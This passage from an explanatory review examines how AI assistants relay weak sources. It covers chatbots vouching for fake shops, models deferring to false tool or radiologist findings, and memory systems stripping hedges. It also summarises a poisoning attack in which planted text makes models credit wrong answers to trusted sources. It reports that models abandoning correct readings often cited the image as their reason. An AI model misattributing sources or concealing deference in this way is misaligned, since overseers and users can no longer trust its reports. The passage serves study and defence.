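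Podqi decided what counted as risky, and it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious because it sells protection against counterfeits. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, explains that the risky category included abandoned web addresses as well as fake shops and suspected sellers of counterfeits. An abandoned address is a hazard because a fraudster can take it over, but a shopper who clicks on it today may find nothing there. Podqi also used its own questions rather than those of real customers, so the test can't show how many people lost money.

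Still, the details are hard to dismiss as a matter of definition. According to Antipov, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Chatbots sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Nobody had asked them only to list what was on the web, and recommending a shop in this way means vouching for it.

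### Why the results differ

These tests seem to contradict one another partly because their percentages have different denominators. In NPR's test, chatbots debunked the propaganda in three-quarters of all answers. In the planted-page experiment, they gave no warning in nearly three-quarters of the answers that used a planted claim, but those 109 answers are 22% of all 504. As a share of all answers, risky sites appeared without a warning in about 8% in Podqi's test (91% of 9%), and about a quarter in NPR's test fell short of a debunking, including the muddled ones.

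These figures are still not equivalent, because an assistant that left out a planted page may have failed to find it, whereas a chatbot that debunked a story had to say it was false. But assistants appear to relay bad material in a minority of cases in all three tests, and usually to give the reader no warning when an answer includes a bad page.

Coverage probably explains much of the remaining difference. NewsGuard's researchers had already written fact-checks of the propaganda stories, and fact-checkers had examined the claims that Vykopal and colleagues used. An assistant that finds such an article can repeat its verdict without judging the original source. No one had written about the planted claims, so the assistant had no verdict to repeat. Podqi's results fit this explanation too. Chatbots gave risky links about half as often for large brands as for small ones, and they gave them in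 16% of answers to questions about international delivery and regional sites, where there may be no genuine page to find. The chatbots were the same in each comparison, so differences between them don't explain these results. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, has also found more errors where questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce.

If so, a good score on well-known falsehoods is weak evidence that an assistant can judge sources, because it may only show that the assistant can find people who have judged them. That is valuable, and many human readers do the same, but it fails on questions where a reader has no one else to consult.

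Search quality matters as well. In Podqi's test, the share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month, so any one figure may not last. The drop may reflect changes to search or filters rather than better judgement by the models. Bing's and Google's summaries had very different success on the same questions, but they use different search engines and different models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of search from the effect of the model.

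Assistants may also choose sources better when they spend longer on a question. In the audit by Vykopal and colleagues, 85.8% of GPT-5's citations were credible in its slower "thinking" mode, compared with 69.8% without it, and non-credible citations fell from 2.2% to 0.4%. Only about a tenth of GPT-5's answers can have come from the thinking mode, because its overall average is so close to the figures without it. If ChatGPT decided when to think, the questions in the two groups may have differed, which could explain some of the improvement.

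Newer or more capable models may be harder to fool, but the tests here are poor evidence either way, because each used different models on different questions. The planted-page experiment used ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are no longer their makers' newest models. Models available at the same time can also differ widely. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models made 6,156 simulated Christmas shopping trips that included an obviously fake offer. They bought it 37% of the time overall, but Claude Opus never did. An average for "AI chatbots" may therefore not describe a particular assistant, and a model that refuses an obvious fake may still miss a less obvious omission, such as the missing author on the spray page.

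None of these tests measures both rates in the filtering formula from the first section. They measure how often false or risky material gets through, but not how often an assistant drops or flags sound material from an equally obscure source. An assistant that ignored every small website would do well in all of them, but it couldn't help someone whose question is answered only on a small website.

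### Agents that defer to their tools

An assistant acting as an agent relies on other programs as well as web pages. It may run a code scanner, query a database or ask another model to read an X-ray, and then pass on the result. It can then make the same errors of omission and commission as the pilots and radiologists who followed their computers.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with models that look for security flaws in computer code. Each model was given a function and notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes were true, and others falsely stated that a safety check existed or that an existing check was missing. The model could have verified every note against the code. The study covered 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

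False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The model tended to look for a check and find it when a note said it was missing, but had no reason to look when a note said it was there. Liu and Gao confirmed this asymmetry on seven further models, where false assurances moved the verdict towards their claim by an average of 16 points more than false alarms did. An assistant that reads web pages in the same way would scrutinise a page calling the spray dangerous and accept one calling it safe, which is the opposite of what a parent needs.

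Instructions were unreliable here too. Telling the model to treat assurances as claims to be verified seemed to work on the first set of functions but failed on a new one. Adding a separate checking step worked better. The model first tested each of the analyser's notes against the code in a separate call, then did its audit with the refuted notes marked. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, without lowering it when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

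This result fits well with Pradhan and Goley's finding that models catch impossible statistics when they see a claim by itself. An assistant could examine each source separately before combining them. But the models in that study also criticised every valid claim they reviewed alone, so a check that only asked whether anything looked questionable would always get a yes. The check would have to report specific, testable flaws.

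The apparent source of a finding may influence a model as much as the finding's content. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) asked four Claude models yes-or-no questions about 20 medical images. After a model had committed to an answer, it received a false finding that contradicted the image, either from an analysis tool it could choose to call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer.

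| Model | False finding from the tool | False finding attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 77% |

The radiologist's supposed authority is only one possible explanation. The tool's finding arrived as structured data after the model asked for it, whereas the radiologist's arrived as ordinary prose in the user's message, so the models may have been deferring to the user. Sonnet 5 also called the tool in only 8 of its 15 eligible cases, so the tool's finding could not have misled it in the other 7. With 13 to 18 cases per model, the percentages are rough. Roy and colleagues acknowledge all these limitations and present the study as a pilot.

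The low figure for Opus 5 is weak evidence that it judges sources well, because in 16 of 18 cases it gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was right or wrong. This suggests that it mostly ignored the tool, which would protect it from the tool's errors but also keep it from using the tool's correct findings. Haiku 4.5 changed its answers readily, and wrong findings harmed its results many times more than right ones helped, partly because it already answered 90% of the questions correctly without help.

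After giving up a correct answer, the models almost never mentioned that the new finding conflicted with their own reading, and they usually cited the image as their reason. In one case, Opus first described a diaphragm with a normal curve. After reading the radiologist's supposed opinion, it reported that the curve was gone. A doctor who saw only the final answer would take it for an independent reading of the image that agreed with the radiologist.

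## How doubt and attribution are lost between source and answer

A writer's admission of how little they know may not reach the reader, because several AI systems can rewrite the text along the way. Suppose the writer of the page about the cleaning spray had been more careful and had only reported what a friend thought. The table shows what happens to that remark in an invented example, where one assistant reads the page and saves a note, and a second agent later uses the note to order supplies for a nursery.

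| Step | Text or action | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Page | "A friend who cleans nurseries said this spray is probably safe around infants. I haven't seen any tests." | Nothing |
| Retrieved passage | "A friend who cleans nurseries said this spray is probably safe around infants." | The remark about tests |
| Summary | "The spray is reportedly safe around infants." | The friend and the word "probably" |
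| Stored memory | "The spray is safe around infants." | Any sign that this was hearsay |
| Second agent | Orders the spray | The chance to ask how anyone knows |

The steps between source and answer turn a report of someone's guess into a flat assertion that the page's writer never made, even though no step adds a new topic or changes a name or number.

Retrieval probably removes the least doubt and attribution. Many systems find text by converting each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and fetching the sentences whose numbers best match the query's. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, measured how similar various sentences were to "Alice's clearance is admin". Versions with "probably" and "reportedly" scored 0.91 and 0.92, and a confident paraphrase scored 0.90, so this kind of search is about as likely to fetch a hedged claim as a confident one. But it returns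 the sentence with its hedge intact, unless the system has split the page in a way that separates the hedge from the claim. Most of the loss happens when a language model rewrites what the search found.

### What a retelling drops first

*Lost Before Translation*, the source of the sweetener experiment described earlier, measured which details survive this rewriting. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran the chain 100 times and tracked 26 details.

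On average, about nine details survived. The town's name always did, but about half of the hedges were gone after a single retelling. That figure matters more for everyday use than the result after 100 steps, because an assistant often summarises a page only once. However, the article contained only two hedges, and the instruction encouraged cutting.

The researchers call the result certainty inflation, in which a tentative claim survives without its hedge. Some hedges probably disappeared along with the claims they qualified, since claims attributed to people disappeared just as fast. Losing those claims also removes doubt. In the original article, a councilman who voted against the plan warned that its budget was likely to rise. Among people who read a version from the end of the chain, 88% knew what share of residents supported the plan, but only 1% could identify the councilman who opposed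 it.

A second test used ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from extremely tentative to absolutely certain. They started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, and all ended near 4.4 after the model had retold them repeatedly. After enough retelling, readers can therefore learn almost nothing from a text's tone about how sure its original author was.

Retelling also raised the credibility ratings described earlier, from 3.78 to 4.42 out of 7 for the cautious text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the assertive one. These gains may have come easily because the researchers had written the originals to sound more hesitant or more certain than ordinary prose, with phrases as extreme as "mathematical fact". A text that already sounded normal might gain less.

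Readers did notice when facts were missing, and rated the retold library article less informative than the original (2.86 against 3.49). Missing doubt may be harder to notice, since a sentence without its "probably" still looks complete.

### A fact that was true once

An agent that works with someone over weeks can't keep every conversation in its context window, so memory products use a language model to turn conversations into short "facts" that the agent retrieves later. Kwon, an independent researcher, tested two such products, mem0 and LangMem, on constructed conversations about who may use a company's computer systems.

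In the most realistic test, nobody tries to deceive the agent. A user mentions that Alice has become an admin, and the conversation moves on to other things. Alice later loses the role and becomes a viewer again, the lowest access level. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then has to grant or deny her requests, or escalate them if it can't reliably determine her access level.

When the same conversation included the news that Alice had lost the role, both products updated their records, and the agent wrongly granted none of the 16 requests. When the change happened outside that conversation, both products kept the promotion as a fact in all four conversations, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

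Neither product could have recorded a change that nobody had reported, but their records gave the agent little reason to check for one. LangMem stored that Alice "was promoted to admin last week", which will still read "last week" a year later. Kwon writes that the stored fact gives no indication of its age, though mem0's record did date the promotion to "around June 19, 2026". An agent could use that date to work out how long ago the promotion happened, but not when anyone had last confirmed it.

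Kwon also planted false remarks about Alice's promotion, in five different wordings, and both products turned all five into confident records. The remarks were casual, though the paper calls them hedged. One user, for example, mentions in passing that "Alice made admin last Friday", without expressing any doubt. The products left out that a user had said it, so this result is evidence of lost attribution rather than lost hedges.

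In a follow-up that gives better evidence on hedges, Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, gave mem0 ten remarks that really were hedged or second-hand. It stored eight notes, and an automatic check flagged five of them as having lost the hedge or attribution. From "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg", mem0 recorded a promotion "around late July or early August 2026", a date that was not in the remark. Eight notes are too few for a reliable rate, and the check can miss losses and raise false alarms.

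The kind of hedge may matter too. In the earlier paper, Kwon tested a third product, Zep, on 12 invented people. Zep never recorded "probably an admin" as fact, but it recorded "rumor has it" claims as fact in 11 of 12 cases. It kept the original remark alongside the new fact, so a later agent could in principle go back to it.

### What the next agent responds to

Kwon put the same false claim, that Alice was an admin, into an agent's instructions in different forms to see how much the wording of a memory matters. The table shows the share of requests that each model wrongly granted. An agent that treated the claim as certain would wrongly grant 81%, a figure that depends only on which requests Kwon included.

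| Wording | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Attributed to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
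| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Kwon concludes that agents respond to the confidence of the phrasing and not to the source. The claim about phrasing is well supported within this task, but the claim about the source goes too far. The flat statement already produced complete belief, so naming an authority could not raise it further. The test does show that agents seldom doubted a confident claim because it was attributed to an ordinary user. However, Kwon didn't test a source with an obvious weakness, such as an unsigned web page, and the previous section described models that strongly preferred some named outlets to others.

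The word "reportedly" had almost no effect, which is a problem because assistants would naturally use it when summarising hearsay. GPT-4o mini and Llama never cited it as a reason for doubt when explaining their decisions. In 18 of 19 cases, Sonnet noted that the clearance rested on unverified memory but still granted access. A newer model, GPT-5.4, wrongly granted only 5% of requests when the claim was worded as hearsay, so more capable models may be less prone to this error.

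Hedges were less effective in a second task, where an agent approved expenses against an overstated budget. When the figure was given without a hedge, every model wrongly approved 38% of requests. Putting "probably" before the figure reduced this to 5% for Haiku but left the others between 30% and 38%. A note that nobody had ever reconciled the figure cut wrongful approvals to 5% or less in all five models. An assistant writing a note for another agent should therefore say plainly when nobody has checked a claim, rather than rely on "probably" or "reportedly".

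### Why an accuracy check misses the loss

An ordinary accuracy check compares the claims in a summary with those in its source. If the source contains "someone said Alice was promoted" and the summary contains "Alice was promoted", the promotion appears in both and the summary passes. The claim about the spray also passes, because a checker looking for its name, infants and safety will find all three on the page. Kwon calls it "factwashing" when a rewrite keeps a claim but removes who made it, how sure they were or when it was true.

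Language models catch only some misleading notes when asked to look for them. Kwon gave two Claude models 44 stored notes, 20 of which a human had judged likely to mislead a later reader. Haiku 4.5 caught 30% of the misleading notes and Sonnet 5 caught half. For some of the notes they missed, the models explained that the note preserved "the key information". They had been asked whether the note would mislead someone, but apparently they checked whether its main claim had survived. Kwon tried only one wording of the question, so another might do better.

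Kwon's alternative is a program that compares each note with its source. Five of its seven checks look for a missing condition, hedge, speaker or date, or a denial that has become an assertion. The other two look for conclusions stored without the figures behind them and totals that nobody can recompute. On the same 44 notes, the program caught 95% of the misleading ones, though about a quarter of its alarms were false. Kwon designed both the program and the comparison, which may have skewed the results in the program's favor. On a set of deliberately unusual phrasings, the ranking reversed, with Haiku catching 92% and the program 58%.

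The program finds most of these losses with word lists, and how well a list works depends on what it has to find. Kwon tested four of the lists on news, encyclopedia and biomedical text in which other researchers had marked the relevant words.

| Type of wording | Share found | Share of detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 94% | 89% |
| Conditions | 67% | 61% |
| Hedges | 66% | 89% |
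| Attribution | 49% | 91% |

A list can cover nearly all the explicit ways to write "not" in English because there are fairly few of them, but there is no such limit on ways to show that a claim is second-hand. Kwon wrote some unusual hedges and attributions, then added 40 terms to a list to catch them. The share the list caught rose from 25% to 92%, but it caught only 14% of a second set of unusual phrases. Three further rounds of additions raised that to 29%.

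A language model does better here when given a narrow task. Kwon showed Haiku 4.5 one sentence at a time, asked whether it contained a hedge or an attribution, and required the model to quote the relevant words. It found 79% of hedges and 60% of attributions, compared with 62% and 45% for the word lists, with about the same precision. This doesn't necessarily produce a better check of whole notes. When Kwon let the model raise alarms about real notes that the word lists had passed, it raised three, all of them false.

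Neither method catches a claim that has become too broad. If "Alice can access the test server" in the source becomes "Alice has server access" in the note, no hedge, speaker or date has disappeared. A summary overgeneralises in the same way when it turns a result from one group of patients into a result about patients in general. Kwon considered raising an alarm whenever a note dropped a qualifying word such as "test", but this would have flagged 86 of 89 acceptable notes. Nearly every summary drops qualifying words, and seeing which ones mattered requires knowledge of the subject.

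Many dropped attributions are harmless too. When Kwon ran the program on summaries of news articles, it flagged 37.5% of the sentences that three human annotators all considered fine. A news summary can often leave out "according to the AP" without misleading anyone.

How often lost doubt causes errors also depends on the material. Kwon judged 94 notes that a model had written from business emails and found 29 bad ones. Only two of these had lost a hedge, speaker, negation or limit. The other 27 contained invented or wrongly inferred claims, such as that two people worked together in logistics, when the email had only asked them a question. For conversations written to include hearsay, 11 of the 20 bad notes had lost one of these details. The size of this difference is uncertain because Kwon was the only judge and, when relabelling 40 notes, gave the same label only 70% of the time.

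Forums and private messages probably contain more hedges than product pages, which tend to state their claims flatly. The original page about the spray had no hedges, so the most important detail an assistant could omit is that the claim comes from a single unsigned page.

### Credit given to the wrong source

Naming the wrong source can do more harm than naming none. A parent who sees no source might ask for one, but the name of a children's hospital gives them a reason not to. In the WhatsApp experiment described earlier, a BBC label made false messages about as believable as unlabelled true ones.

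*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the EBU and BBC audit described earlier, counted both kinds of failure and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini therefore produced more than half of the problem answers, and the other three averaged about 18%.

The journalists used the free versions of the assistants and began each question with a request to use their own organisation's material where possible. That request may have raised the error rate by encouraging assistants to credit a broadcaster even when they had found nothing suitable from it.

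When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini based part of its answer on a Radio France segment without mentioning that the segment was satire. Its link led to a video from the British newspaper the Telegraph that contained none of the information. Gemini credited another claim to a Wikipedia page, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled Le Monde article. A reader would have mistaken a joke for a public broadcaster's reporting and struggled to find out who had made the other claim.

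The BBC's own tests suggest that assistants were improving. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in its first round of research, published in February 2025, to 37% in this audit. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), mentioned plans to look for ways to repeat the research regularly. In July 2026, the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

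An attacker can also cause this kind of misattribution on purpose. In *CiteShade*, Guo (2026) tested six open models on questions to be answered from several sources, one of which an attacker controlled. The other sources still contained the evidence for the right answer. The attack raised the rate of wrong answers from 1% to 68%. In the model that cited its sources most often, 64% of answers were wrong and credited to a trusted source that did not support them, even when the planted text gave the model no instructions.

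A strict check of the cited page should reveal that it doesn't support the answer, but a loose check might miss this because the trusted page is relevant to the question. Even a successful check can't show where the wrong answer came from. Software that "repairs" a citation by finding a better match could make the problem worse by leaving the planted claim in place with a more convincing link.

Guo's defence tests which source influenced the answer. The system removes one source at a time and measures how much the model's probabilities for the answer change. If Δ*ᵢ* is the change after removing source *i*, then

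citation gap = (largest Δ*ᵢ*) − (Δ of the cited source)

The gap is zero when the cited source had the most influence. If removing the children's hospital's page does not change the answer but removing the unsigned page does, the gap is large and the hospital does not deserve the credit. In every case Guo measured this way, the planted source had the most influence.

This approach takes extra computation, because the system has to reassess the answer once for each source. It can also fail when several pages repeat the same claim, because removing any one of them leaves the others to support the answer, so each may seem unimportant. After finding the source that produced a claim, the assistant still has to judge whether that source is reliable.

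### Storing a claim with its wording and origin

Labeling a stored claim "unverified" is the simplest remedy for lost doubt, but it is unreliable. When Kwon added the label to mem0's false records about Alice, wrongful grants fell from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. In another version of the task, a similar label had no effect on two of the five models. Labeling also caused problems when the memory was correct, as Haiku then escalated 74% of requests that it should have decided itself.

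A direct instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrongful grants about Alice. But it also led every model to escalate every request to a person when the memory was right, which is safe but makes the memory useless.

Preserving the doubt when writing the memory works better. Kwon told the model that writes the notes to keep any hedge or attribution and never to turn a tentative claim into a settled fact. On hearsay, this cut wrongful grants from 45% to 10%. The notes still stated claims from authoritative sources confidently, and the agent kept acting on them correctly.

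Storing the user's exact words was less effective by itself. It stopped wrongful grants only for Sonnet, while the other four models still granted 72% of requests. This is unsurprising, since the planted remark sounded confident. Combining the exact words with the "unverified" label reduced wrongful grants to 6% or less in every model except Qwen, which neither measure affected.

The most effective remedy was a second source. When Kwon gave the agent a staff directory that correctly listed Alice as a viewer, all three models tested made the right decision every time, without escalating. The directory was always correct by design, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the second source is also out of date. Preserving hedges offers little protection against a liar, who can write the lie confidently.

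These results suggest how an assistant should store the friend's remark about the spray. A single sentence with a label is not enough, because a later step can separate the two. A fuller record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | An unnamed friend of the page's author thinks the spray is probably safe around infants. Nobody has verified this. |
| Original words | "A friend who cleans nurseries said this spray is probably safe around infants. I haven't seen any tests." |
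| Original source | The friend, who is unnamed |
| Where the assistant found it | The page's address, and its author if known |
| Dates | When the page appeared, if known, and when the assistant read it |
| Confirmation | None found |

An assistant should state any doubt in the same sentence as the claim, since another agent may retrieve only that sentence. It should also keep the source's original words so that a later agent can correct a bad paraphrase. It should write any new summary from those words rather than from its previous summary, because each retelling may drop a hedge. For the same reason, any automatic check should compare the new version with the original text.

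An assistant should replace "last week" with an actual date if it knows when the source was written. Otherwise, it should leave the date blank to avoid mem0's mistake of inventing one. It should separately record when it last confirmed the claim. If the page's author later withdraws the remark, the assistant can use the stored address to find every note that depends on the remark.

Finally, an agent should not take a consequential step based on one stored claim. It needs a second source that could reveal a mistake in the first, so two notes made from the same page don't count. For the nursery's order, that might be a safety regulator's record of the spray. If the agent can't find a second source, it should leave the spray off the order and tell the staff that the only support for it is an unnamed friend's opinion.

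## Wording a relayed claim so that a weak source shows

An assistant that has kept track of a claim's source and the doubts about it still has to convey both in a sentence or two that a reader will understand. It will often use a hedge, such as "The spray may be safe around infants." A parent can't tell from that sentence whether the evidence is weak or the assistant is unsure of its own reading. The sentence also doesn't show that the claim came from a web page.

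### What a hedge can leave unclear

An answer can tell the reader who makes a claim, how good that source is, and how sure the assistant is. The table lists three situations in which an assistant might write that the spray "may be safe" and gives a more informative sentence for each.

| Situation | Better wording | What the parent can do |
|---|---|---|
| The claim comes from an interested party | "The manufacturer says the spray is safe around infants." | Look for someone with nothing to sell |
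| The only source is weak | "The only support I found is an unsigned web page with no test results." | Look for a better source, or do without the spray |
| The source is good, but the assistant may have misread it | "A children's hospital has a leaflet on this spray, but the scan is blurred and I may have the age limit wrong." | Open the leaflet |

The last column shows the main reason to distinguish these. Opening the hospital's leaflet will resolve a parent's doubt, but a parent who opens the unsigned page will find that it supports the assistant's sentence and may be reassured for no good reason.

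An assistant can also be quite sure that a source is weak. It may not know whether the spray is safe, but it can see that the page has no author. Describing the page takes less self-knowledge than estimating how likely the answer is to be right, which models still do poorly. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Their hedges also vary for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), which analysed the output of five commercial models, reports that the conversation and the subject area heavily influence how models express uncertainty.

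Stating the claim, source and certainty separately may also help later agents. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), notes with a separate field for each kept the original degree of doubt 30.3% of the time when a memory system compressed them, compared with 14.4% for ordinary prose.

### What readers do with "I'm not sure"

*U-Lens* (2026) lists some of the choices researchers have studied in wording uncertainty: how strong the doubt is, whose perspective it comes from, and how much of the text it covers. Source quality is another, but the main experiments on wording did not vary it. They show how readers respond to doubt about an answer, but an assistant relaying the claim about the spray also needs to convey how good its source is.

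Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether it matters whose doubt a hedge expresses. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that are hard to look up. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real Copilot answers. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no hedges. In two other groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, regardless of whether the answer was right. One of these groups saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

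| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

Only first-person hedges significantly changed agreement and accuracy compared with no hedges. But first-person and impersonal hedges did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so this doesn't show that first-person wording works better. People were less willing to use the system in future when it used first-person hedges (2.91 out of 5) than when it used impersonal ones (3.36).

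An exploratory breakdown suggests that first-person and impersonal hedges may work differently. When a wrong answer carried a hedge, 52.0% of people got the question right with the first-person wording and 48.0% with the impersonal one. When a wrong answer carried no hedge, the figures were 43.6% and 32.8%, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. Most of the first-person advantage therefore came from answers without a hedge. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system, while "It's not clear" made them warier of one answer, but the estimates are imprecise.

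People's explanations of the hedges are consistent with this. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed them to the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting or unreliable information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%), though with about 90 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. A few people thought the system hedged to seem human or to avoid blame, which would give them little reason to doubt the answer itself.

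When a source is weak, the parent should doubt that source, not everything the assistant writes. "It's not clear" conveys this better than "I'm not sure", but it could also mean that experts disagree.

The experiment also makes hedging look more useful than it would be with a more accurate assistant, because its assistant was wrong half the time. Impersonal hedges cut acceptance of wrong answers by about 15 percentage points and of right ones by about 12. By the condition given earlier for prompts to check, an assistant that is right 90% of the time should hedge every answer this way only if accepting a wrong answer does at least about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Some of the effect may come from removing the opening "Yes" or "No" that each hedge replaced, rather than from the doubt it expressed.

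Later work mostly supports the idea that readers respond to such wording. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites this experiment and one by Xu and colleagues as evidence that how confident an AI seems affects how much people rely on it. In a pilot with only six participants, reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* by Sohn, Hong and Park, people checked citations for 70% of answers with "I'm not sure" and 30% of answers without it.

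Readers seem to respond more to how strong the doubt is than to what it is about. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it opened with "I am certain it's". The figures for "I believe it's" and "It is likely it's" were 64% and 68%, although the first describes the speaker's opinion and the second the world. Most of the reported percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little.

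### Matching the words to the evidence

If readers trust an answer less when it is hedged more strongly, an assistant's hedges can help them only if the strongest ones go on the answers most likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much readers lose when an assistant doesn't hedge this way. They showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a GPT-4o model, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

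The study's main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the ratings of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the answers' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

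Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers' confidence rose with each step. In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' accuracy.

Yet people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Someone who learns that answer C is doubtful still doesn't know whether A, B or D is right. A parent is better placed, because they can act on the doubt alone by not buying the spray.

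A model that has just read a weak page calling the spray safe may be confident in the answer "safe" because the page supports it. If the model matched its wording to that internal confidence, it would hide the weakness of the page.

Long explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers scored 0.54 at telling them apart with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, similarly found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. A warning about a source should therefore be short, since a paragraph of caveats might make the answer look well researched.

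### Coloured text and general disclaimers

An interface can use coloured highlighting to show doubt about a claim without changing its wording. Li and Aral conclude from their experiment on AI search that such highlighting reduces trust whether it indicates high or low confidence.

Their data don't support the part about high confidence, because no group saw only green, the high-confidence colour. Participants saw either green and orange together or orange alone, and trust was 0.338 points lower with orange alone. The overall drop of 0.157 points averages the two versions. If participants saw each about equally often, orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and the two colours together barely changed it. Readers seem to have reacted to seeing only signs of low confidence.

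Li and Aral told participants that green meant Google had found similar content on the web, and orange that it had found different content or nothing relevant. The colours therefore had little to do with the model's confidence, which makes the result more useful here, since an assistant should convey that nothing else supports the claim about the spray. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so the experiment can't show whether they doubted the orange sentences and still believed the green ones. They also spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer, which doesn't suggest closer reading.

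More detailed marking is not necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions like those used by Kim and colleagues. Each group saw the AI's answers with one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, shading on individual words, or none of these. Shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. People with the diagram opened the AI's links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no scores. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

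This experiment comes closest to comparing a flag on each claim with a flag on the whole answer, but it doesn't settle which works better, because the displays differed both in format and in how the researchers calculated the scores. The shading showed how predictable each word had been to the model, which is a poor guide to whether a claim is well supported. For example, a model may split its probability between "safe" and "harmless", which makes either word less predictable even though the claim is the same.

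General disclaimers seem to do very little. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 German adults a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half had first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. How people already felt about chatbots mattered far more.

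The result was much the same when the researchers left out the 55% of participants who failed a question about whether they had been told about the data sources, so inattention probably doesn't explain it. Greussing and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer may have been too generic, and cite earlier research in which specific warnings worked better. The sunscreen information was also correct, so readers who ignored the disclaimer made no mistake. Similarly, when Li and Aral gave one group a general account of how AI search works, including its tendency to misrepresent facts, trust changed by only 0.011 points.

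### Whether readers notice "says" and "claims"

The verb in an attribution can imply a judgment about the claim. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) lists "show", "reveal" and "point out" among the verbs that affirm what follows, and "claim" and "allege" among those that cast doubt on it. If an assistant writes that the page's author "points out" that the spray is safe, it has endorsed the claim. If it writes "claims", it hints that the author is wrong, which it doesn't know either. "Says" is more neutral.

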